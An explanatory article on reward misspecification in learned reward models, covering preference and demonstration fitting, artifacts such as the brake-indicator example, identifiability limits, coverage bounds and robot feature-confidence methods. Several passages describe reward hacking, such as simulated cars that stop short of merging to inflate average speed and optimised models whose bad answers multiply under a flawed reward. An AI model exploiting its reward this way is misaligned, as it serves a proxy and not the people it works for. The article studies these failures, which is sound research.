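# Reward misspecification in learned reward models: artifacts of training data and human intent

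## How a reward is learned from human feedback, and what it means for it to be misspecified

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that earn a high score. The function that assigns the score is the reward function, and the rule the system uses to choose actions or answers is its policy. Designers can write the reward function by hand or fit one to human feedback, in which case it is called a reward model. Robotics researchers use reward models to teach robot arms household tasks. Chatbot developers use them to steer language models towards answers that people rate highly, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language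 models of the time.

A reward function, whether written or learned, is misspecified when it differs from the reward that reflects what the person wants in a way that changes which behaviour comes out best. A learned reward can be misspecified even when nobody makes a mistake. People may answer honestly, and the function may predict their answers well by using a pattern unrelated to their reasons for giving them.

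### Why designers learn rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, but nobody knows which function of camera pixels and joint angles is high exactly when the egg is good. A designer can use a simple formula that roughly fits, but the robot will often maximise the formula without satisfying the user. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that the formula may omit something the user cares about or contain a quirk that the system can exploit.

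People can often tell a good result from a bad one even when they cannot write a formula for it. But having a person score everything the system does would take too long, because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge a small sample and trained a neural network to predict their judgements. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The judgements covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the network extrapolated from them to score the rest.

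Besides making comparisons, people can give feedback by demonstrating the task, either doing it themselves or guiding the robot's arm through it, or by correcting the robot, pushing it off its course while it moves. One demonstration carries more information than one comparison. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows this in a small grid world, where a demonstration rules out more reward functions. But people struggle to demonstrate movement for a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own, and corrections take effort and skill. Comparisons are easier to give, and they are the most common feedback in RLHF.

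### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard rule for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers option A to option B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a whole answer or clip (for a clip, the sum of the scores of its steps). With equal scores the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings yields the odds that one beats the other.

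Fitting means adjusting the parameters of $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In practice the computer minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A confident and correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum (0.05 at a lead of 3), while the same confidence in the wrong option adds about 3. The sum includes people's choices but not their reasons, and most of the later problems follow from that. The rule is also used outside language models. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to annotators' judgements of which of two drives by an autonomous vehicle was more ethical.

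The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's choices reflect a single reward function and that the person errs more often the closer the two options are in reward. It also implies that errors become very rare when the gap is wide, but human raters still make mistakes in those cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random.

Comparisons also do not record how strongly an evaluator prefers one option to another. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator for whom option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator overlooks its merit 60% of the time and counts it as 0. Even with those zeros included, B averages 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit will therefore score A about 0.4 higher than B, however many comparisons are collected.

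### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

A demonstration comes without a rejected alternative, so the fitting rule has to supply one. Researchers call the inference of a reward from demonstrated behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and its maximum-entropy form goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each possible path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation or an answer on which a reward can depend: miles of motorway in a route, say, or the distance to a laptop, or the length of a text. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$, and the chance that a person takes a path grows exponentially with its reward:

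$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\xi')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the paths that the person could have taken, and these serve as the rejected alternatives. Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient, which tells the computer how to change the weights, is a plain subtraction:

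$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \text{average features in the demonstrations} - \text{average features the model expects}$$

If drivers cover more motorway miles on average than the current weights predict, the weight on motorway miles goes up, and the adjustments end when the observed and predicted averages agree. Many probability distributions over paths would match those averages. The exponential one has the greatest entropy, so it favours no path more than the averages require.

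Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Using 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns, the fitted model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the weights predict where taxis go, but weaker evidence about what the drivers care about, since a weight on motorway miles could reflect safety, fuel or habit.

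*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a variant of this approach the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, and *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) still uses the maximum-entropy form to fit a robot's reward.

Its assumption about the person is close to that of Bradley-Terry: people mostly choose what has the higher reward, and they miss in proportion to how little is at stake. Jeon and colleagues show that both rules are cases of one formula,

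$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $\psi$ translates an option into robot behaviour, and $\beta$ is the person's reliability, from 0 (random choice) upwards. If $\beta = 1$ and there are two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If $C$ contains every possible path and $r$ is a weighted sum of features, it is the maximum-entropy rule. The formula also covers corrections if $C$ contains all the pushes the person could have given and $\psi$ turns a push into a smoothly bent version of the robot's planned path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same framework for all three kinds of feedback.

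The combined formula also shows that someone has to specify the options the person was choosing from, which is easy to miss in the separate rules. In a comparison both options are on the screen, but in a demonstration the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

### Intended rewards, artifacts and the brake indicator

The goal of fitting a reward model is to recover the intended reward, the scoring that reflects what the person actually wants. Nobody observes this reward directly. Feedback is evidence about it, and Jeon and colleagues consider any formula the person writes down to be evidence too.

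Such evidence can mislead, as in the example of a car whose dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced this example for a policy that copies the driver directly, without a reward. It compares two networks, one trained on images of the windshield and dashboard, the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded driving, but on the road only the network trained without the dashboard drives well. The other brakes only when the indicator is on, which happens only after someone brakes.

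Michaud and colleagues applied the example to rewards. A system observes a human driver and learns to give positive reward to braking while the indicator light is on. This reward fits the data because the light was on every time the driver braked. But it doesn't capture why the driver braked, which may have been to avoid a pedestrian, so a policy trained on it would likely be unsafe.

The indicator is an artifact, a pattern that predicts the feedback in the training data but is not a reason for the person's judgement. More recordings of the same kind will not expose it, because braking and the light occur together in those too. Exposing it requires distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters later. A new environment can cause this shift, and so can the system itself, because once it drives, its own actions determine what the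 dashboard displays.

This problem has several names. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts unseen preferences accurately but produces a policy that performs badly under the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for a reward model's dependence on spurious correlations, which are statistical links that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization looks similar but happens at a different stage, when a policy trained on a correct reward still learns the wrong goal. For example, if the coin in the video game CoinRun is always on the right during training, an agent that receives the correct reward can learn to run right instead of fetching the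 coin.

Artifacts are not the whole of the problem, because a learned reward can depart from the intended one for three separate reasons, all of which Casper and colleagues survey for RLHF:

- The data may not settle which reward lies behind them, as when the light and the driver's real reason for braking always occur together.
- The features may be unable to express what the person wants, as when the system has no input from which it could detect a pedestrian.
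- The feedback may itself depart from what the person wants, as when a nervous driver brakes for no good reason.

Each problem needs a different fix. Recordings from a car with a broken indicator bulb would separate the light from the pedestrian in the data, but they would not help a system that cannot detect pedestrians. More recordings of a nervous driver would only teach the system to copy the nervousness more exactly.

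### How a hand-written proxy differs

In an older picture of misspecification, a designer writes a formula as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine such proxies in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and sorted them into misweighting, wrong ontology and wrong scope. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, gentle acceleration. A misweighted proxy includes both but gives acceleration too little weight. A proxy with the wrong ontology measures the same concept with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too small an area. If the city monitors only its highways, for example, congestion moves to the local streets.

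When the proxy reward replaced commute time with average speed, small policy networks controlling a car on a slip road merged onto the highway as intended, but larger ones stopped the car before it could merge. The cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, then did not have to slow down, so average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the stopped car's passengers made no progress. The true reward fell for five of the study's nine proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with a wrong ontology, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of misspecification by danger.

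All of these errors were visible in the reward formula. Anyone who reads "average speed" there can ask what happens to a car that never joins the traffic. A learned reward can also substitute speed for commute time if the two are correlated in the recorded traffic, but nobody chose that substitution, and there is no line in a neural network where a reader could find it. The error also depends on which examples people happened to judge, so a second round of data collection could produce a different one. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that RLHF can reduce the exploitation of rewards relative to hand-written proxies, and for a task like scrambling eggs there is no good formula to use instead.

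### Misspecification and hacking

Reward misspecification is a fault in a reward function. Amin and colleagues, for example, use the term for a learned reward that captures proxies of success instead of the user's true objective. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimises such a function. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance according to the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

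Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy counts every room as 1. The proxy ranks attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1. The owner agrees, by 2.5 to 2, and the proxy never reverses the owner's preference between any other sets of rooms either. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the proxy still ranks attic and bedroom higher, which is the wrong choice when the owner can have only one or the other. An inaccurate reward can be harmless or harmful, depending on the size of the error and on the alternatives. Michaud and colleagues found a learned reward whose outputs were badly off in a modified grid world, while the policy trained on it did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

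Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy may randomise freely among its actions, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Hardly any proxy is safe by this standard, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find it too restrictive. They also want a definition that excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins for the true one. For example, a system that maximises the exact negative of the true reward will do terribly, but it has not hacked anything. They therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

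A reward model that has learned an artifact can easily meet that requirement. People judge samples of the base policy's behaviour, and if the model predicts those judgements well, its scores will correlate with the true reward on that behaviour, whatever pattern it relies on. Whether hacking follows depends on how far training then moves the policy from the base. Someone who used the brake-indicator reward only to find moments of braking in recordings of human drivers would get sensible results and might never discover the flaw.

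## Why limited feedback fits more than one reward

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's answers on accuracy, which is the rater's reason for preferring an answer, and length, which is an artifact. The score is $r = a \cdot \text{accuracy} + b \cdot \text{length}$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a comparison gives information about a weight only if the two answers differ in the corresponding feature. If the better answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, it scores $a + b$ higher, and the rater's choice is evidence only about that sum.

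Now let every training pair differ by (1, 1), and let raters choose the more accurate answer 88% of the time. Any weights that add up to 2 fit these choices equally well, because $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. They disagree about a pair that differs by (1, −1), in which the more accurate answer is the shorter one:

| Weights (a, b) | Chance given to the better answer, training pairs (1, 1) | Chance given to the better answer, new pair (1, −1) |
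|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

More pairs of the old kind narrow the estimate of $a + b$ but not of $a - b$. A test on held-out pairs from the same source would not help either, since all three reward models do equally well there. But if the rater picks the accurate answer in a single pair of the new kind, the odds of (2, 0) against (0, 2) rise by a factor of about 7, and a second such choice brings the total factor to about 55. The old pairs do not offset this, however many there are, because they fit equally well whatever $a - b$ is.

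Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. Write $\theta^*$ for the true weights, $\hat\theta$ for the fitted ones and $\delta_i$ for the feature difference in the $i$-th of $n$ pairs. The error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, is

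$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((\hat\theta - \theta^*) \cdot \delta_i\big)^2}$$

If the true reward weights are (2, 0) and the model learns (0, 2), the error is (−2, 2). The dot product of this error with (1, 1) is zero, so by this measure a model that rewards only length has no error.

### What the fitting procedure picks among equals

Training still has to end with one set of weights, and when the data leave several open, the algorithm settles the matter. Take training pairs that differ by (0.5, 2), so that length varies four times as much as accuracy. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

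$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot \delta)\big)\,\delta$$

so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along $\delta$ itself. If they start at zero, they end at some multiple of (0.5, 2), with four times as much weight on length as on accuracy. For a lead of 2 the weights are about (0.24, 0.94).

These weights also have the smallest norm, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = 0.97$, of all those that give this lead. The weights (4, 0), which ignore length, fit just as well but have a norm of 4, so a penalty on large weights, a common guard against overfitting, also favors the artifact. On a new pair that differs by (0.5, −2), the smallest-norm weights score the better answer 1.76 below the worse one and give it a 15% chance of being preferred.

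The procedure puts the most weight on whichever feature varies most in the units the designer happened to choose, whether or not that feature is an artifact. If accuracy had varied by 2 and length by 0.5, it would have put most of the weight on accuracy and given the better answer an 85% chance on the reversed pair. Measuring length in different units would also change the result.

A neural network builds its own features, so fixed units can't explain which ones it relies on. But networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on patterns that are easy to compute, even when a more complicated pattern predicts equally well. This tendency is called simplicity bias. The linear example is a rough analogue, in which the favored features are those that vary a lot. It doesn't prove anything about large networks, and it is hard to tell in advance which patterns will be easy for a given network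 to compute. Still, artifacts will often be easier than the intended feature. Counting words is easier than checking a claim, and a dashboard light, which is a bright spot in a fixed place, is easier to detect than pedestrians, who vary in shape. When the intended feature is the easier one, the same bias helps the network learn it.

### Ambiguity that remains with unlimited data

The right pair of answers resolves the two-feature example if the model has the intended feature. Other ambiguities remain however much feedback people give. A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out that set for rewards inferred from behaviour. In their setting, a reward can depend on the situation $s$, the action and the resulting situation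 $s'$. A reward one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ (the discount) of the same reward now.

They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of these changes:

- Multiplying the reward by a positive number.
- Potential shaping, which means adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step for some function $\Phi$ of the situation. What one step adds, the next takes away, so over a whole path only $-\Phi$ of the starting situation remains, which is the same for every policy.
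- Redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same.

How much a demonstration reveals about the reward depends on how the person chooses actions. If the chance of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value (Boltzmann rationality), unlimited observation determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The learned reward then ranks every policy correctly. A person who never makes a mistake reveals less. Someone who always takes tea when offered tea, coffee or water shows that tea is best but not whether coffee beats water. This is enough to serve the person well while tea is available, but not to choose between coffee and water when it runs out.

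Raters' mistakes are informative in comparisons too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if raters err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward completely, except for steps that can never happen. Under that model, the error rate shows how much better one option is than another. A rater who never errs reveals only a ranking. Ranking A above B and B above C doesn't show whether B is better than a coin flip between A and C, a choice a policy may face in an environment with chance events.

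This holds only while the reward is used in the environment where the system learned it. Suppose a company can send parcels by road, which is worth 0.5 to the customer, or by a ferry that is late half the time. The customer values punctual delivery at 2 and late delivery at 0, so the ferry is worth 1 on average. A learned reward of −8 for punctual delivery and 10 for late delivery also averages 1, so a company using it would still choose the ferry. If the ferry becomes punctual 60% of the time, its true value rises to 1.2 but its learned value falls to −0.8, so the improvement makes the company switch to road.

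Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the environment's dynamics, however small, can make previously interchangeable rewards as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. When two rewards are far apart on this measure, optimising one can produce poor results under the other. Changing the discount has the same effect. The bonuses in potential shaping cancel only at the discount for which they were computed. At any other discount, each visited situation leaves a remainder proportional to its $\Phi$, and nothing limits the size of $\Phi$.

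These are worst cases. The data do not rule out the reward of −8 and 10, but a fitting method that favours small numbers would more likely give both outcomes a reward of 1. That reward misses the value of punctuality and still leads to choosing the ferry. The result about dynamics also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out. They add that if the new environment contains very different situations from the old one, the learned reward there will mostly reflect the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in preference among solutions that fit. The two-feature example illustrates this because short accurate answers never occurred in training.

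### How wrong the model of the person can be

The discussion so far has taken the algorithm's model of the person to be correct. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong that model can be. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best policies correctly if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the learned reward has to rank *all* policies correctly, the algorithm can be wrong only about $\beta$, the person's reliability in the choice formula. An algorithm that assumes the person acts flawlessly tolerates no deviation from that assumption.

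Mistakes about how the person values the future are more serious. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the person uses 0.94, the inferred reward can be off by about half the maximum distance, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. The error can be this large however close the two discount factors are, and mistaken beliefs about the environment's dynamics can have the same effect. This is a problem because designers of reinforcement learning systems tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and behavioural research suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate.

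Another of their theorems shows that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small misreading of the person's behaviour can produce a completely wrong reward. The proof relies on a person who is nearly indifferent to everything. Such a person acts almost at random, and so does someone with equally faint but opposite preferences, so a tiny error is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate consider such weak preferences unlikely, which makes the theorem less worrying than it looks.

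Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann for algorithms that infer both the reward and the person's way of acting from the same behaviour. Even if such an algorithm prefers the simplest combination, some degenerate combinations always remain that fit the behaviour without describing the person correctly. Improving the model of the person by hand is more promising. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), also cited by Skalse and Abate, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

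### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

A reward that fits the data closely can produce a bad policy even when the model of the person is perfect. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single situation with four possible actions, where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For a certain way of sampling the pairs, the policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, for *every* number of comparisons above one. Yet the fitting error, measured along the feature differences between the compared actions, goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. This is an existence proof that uses a sampling scheme chosen to produce the failure, so it doesn't show how often real datasets behave this way.

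A single overrated option can make a policy that maximises a fitted reward go wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between slot machines. Even with plenty of data on a good machine, a bad one with only a few recorded plays can have a higher estimated reward by luck.

This does not require luck, though. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a base model that gives a bad answer, worth −1, with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise gives a good one, worth 0. A reward model scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones $+g$. Its mean squared error on the base model's answers is $\epsilon(1+g)^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $g = 1$, the error is 0.004, which would look excellent in an evaluation. Training on this reward multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta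 r}$, up to normalisation, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\eta$ is the strength of optimisation. The share of bad answers rises from 0.1% to 13% at $\eta = 5$ and to 96% at $\eta = 10$.

Their first theorem bounds the loss in such cases. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labelled answers came. Then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot C \cdot \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

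Regret is how far a policy falls short of one trained on the true reward, counting a penalty for moving away from the base model. The variance is the error on the labelled answers. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of how often an optimised policy gives an answer to how often that answer appears under $\rho$, across policies trained on $r$, on $h$ or on any blend of the two. In the example with $\eta = 10$, bad answers become about 960 times as common as in the labelled sample, so the tiny error is multiplied by the same factor.

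A reward model can also underrate a good option, and the system won't discover the mistake from its own experience because it avoids that option. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action yields a reward half the time, as the model correctly predicts. The other yields a reward nine times in ten, but the model predicts one in ten. The policy therefore always chooses the safe action, and the model's predictions are exactly right for everything the system observes.

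### What enough coverage would cost

If $C$ is finite and moderate, the bound becomes a guarantee, because enough labels can make the variance as small as desired. The coverage needed depends on the method. A method that simply maximises the fitted reward needs good data on every policy it might choose, since any of them could be overrated. A pessimistic method scores each policy at the low end of what the data allow, so it is less likely to choose poorly covered ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that such a method needs good data only on the best policy.

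Zhu and colleagues show that, with pessimism, the shortfall is of the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the data cover the features of the best policy. In the worst case, no method improves on this by more than a constant factor. The number of labels needed for a given shortfall therefore grows with $\Lambda^2$. In the two-feature example, if a fraction $p$ of the pairs differ by (1, −1) and the rest by (1, 1), then $\Lambda^2 = 1/p$ for a choice between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. If the share of (1, −1) pairs falls from a half to 1%, the same guarantee takes fifty times as many labels. If there are no such pairs, no number of labels is enough. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the pool of examples lacks a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling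 strategy can recover it from labels alone.

Covering every policy is impractical for language models. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) observes that the training answers would provide this coverage if the model generating them gave every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large.

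Developers therefore use a penalty to keep the trained policy close to the base model, so that the data only needs to cover nearby policies. Song and colleagues prove that this weaker condition is sufficient for the usual procedure of fitting a reward model and then training on it, but not for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Even a nearby policy can give some answers far more often than the base model does. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. A divergence of just 1 allows an answer that the new policy gives 10% of the time to have become about 22,000 times as common as before. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty as a practical form of pessimism, because their exact method may not be directly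 usable when the reward is a neural network.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on which answers people label. Suppose that in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example there are 1,000 different bad answers, with a combined probability of 0.1%, and that a label corrects the reward only for the answer that received it. By their formulas, even 1.8 million labels on the base model's own answers would very probably leave many of the bad ones overrated. About 20,000 labels are enough, with 95% confidence, if the sample favours answers that an optimised policy might give. But to choose that sample, they have to assume that the true reward lies within a known distance of the learned one, which they concede is usually impossible to verify.

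Assuming that each label corrects only one answer makes the problem harder than it usually is. A real reward model generalises, so a few labels can correct a whole class of answers, as one reversed pair did for length and accuracy. But the model also came to reward length because it generalised.

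## Bobu et al.: rewards built on the wrong features

In the example of accuracy and length, one well-chosen pair of answers could expose the artifact because the reward model already had a feature for accuracy. A robot, however, may have no feature for what its owner cares about. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table, and its reward depends only on how far its hand is from the table. The cup is tilted, so the owner grabs the arm and turns it until the cup is upright, which also brings the hand a little closer to the table. The robot cannot represent tilt and can only change its weight on distance, so it infers that the owner wants the cup lower.

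Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show this problem on a real robot arm. When the robot treated every correction as evidence about the features in its model, it learned weights on distance that were unrelated to what the person wanted, and its path began to oscillate.

A robot's hypothesis space is the set of rewards that its features can express. The space is misspecified if the intended reward lies far outside it. Keeping a probability for each candidate reward, a common way to handle uncertainty, doesn't solve this. The probabilities must add up to 1, so each correction moves belief from some candidates to others even when all of them are wrong.

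### Estimating whether any reward fits

The solution that Bobu and colleagues propose relies on $\beta$, the person's reliability in the choice formula. Designers usually fix it in advance. Here the robot estimates it together with the weights $\theta$. After a demonstration $\xi$, the robot updates its belief $b$ about both:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta), \qquad P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot \phi(\xi')}}$$

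If the demonstration scores well under some weights, those weights combined with a high $\beta$ make it probable. If it scores poorly under all weights, only a low $\beta$ can account for it, since a low $\beta$ makes all paths about equally likely. At $\beta = 0$ the formula gives the same probability whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot learns nothing about the weights from the demonstration. Bobu and colleagues call the estimated $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence. They fix the length of $\theta$ at 1 because otherwise doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would leave every probability unchanged, and the size of $\beta$ would be meaningless.

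For demonstrations the robot can do this calculation afterwards, by comparing 19 combinations of weights with nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. A push leaves no time for that, because the robot has to respond while it moves. So it takes a shortcut. It works out how the push $u$ changed its features, finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them by the same amount, and computes

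$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose the robot tracks only its height, and someone pushes the hand down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.3. A straight downward push of 1 would have had the same effect on height, and the squared forces differ by 0.09. With a sideways force of 3 they differ by 9, so the confidence is a hundred times lower. A person who only wanted to lower the hand would hardly push that hard to the side.

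The robot then changes its weights by

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, w\, \big(\phi(\xi_{\text{pushed}}) - \phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

Here $\xi_{\text{planned}}$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_{\text{pushed}}$ is that path bent by the push, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $w$ is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary update from earlier work, and at $w = 0$ the weights don't change. To turn $\hat\beta$ into $w$, Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes for which they knew what the person was trying to correct. The robot doesn't learn that the owner wanted the cup upright, but it avoids learning something false about height.

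### What low confidence catches and what it misses

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The method worked as intended both when the robot had the feature people cared about and when it didn't. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. It also inferred the right reward from all 12 together, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief was spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest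 values of $\beta$.

It did less well when people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Distance to the laptop was an artifact here, but it explained the demonstration well, so the robot's confidence did not reveal the mistake.

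Other people in the same trial took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations had the same effect as the reversed pair in the length example. Pooling all 12 lowered the confidence, but the laptop remained the leading explanation.

The method can also lose confidence when the right feature is present. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature was the sum of the distances to the table along the path, which is smallest if the hand drops to the table at once. The method therefore treated a single natural demonstration as careless, and it found the right weights only when it used all 12 demonstrations together. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

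To test the method on corrections, Bobu et al. recorded pushes from 12 more people. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes that the robot could not explain still changed the features it did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned from those too. Then 12 participants corrected the arm as it moved, in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct, the new method brought the robot's path closer to the desired one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001). In the other two, the methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task, which makes sense because the method only stops the robot from drawing false conclusions.

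These are small studies of one simple task with a handful of features, and the main weakness is likely to grow with the number of features. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng use the term "feature confusion" for cases where the robot lacks the feature a person has in mind but can still explain the person's input using other features. This happens more often as the representation becomes more expressive. Varied input can eventually expose the error, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it, but a robot that has to decide after one or two pushes doesn't have enough input.

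### Learning from the raw state instead

A designer can let a neural network compute the reward from everything the robot senses instead of choosing features by hand. This approach is called deep inverse reinforcement learning. The input then probably contains the person's reason, so the hypothesis space is no longer too small, but it includes many rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

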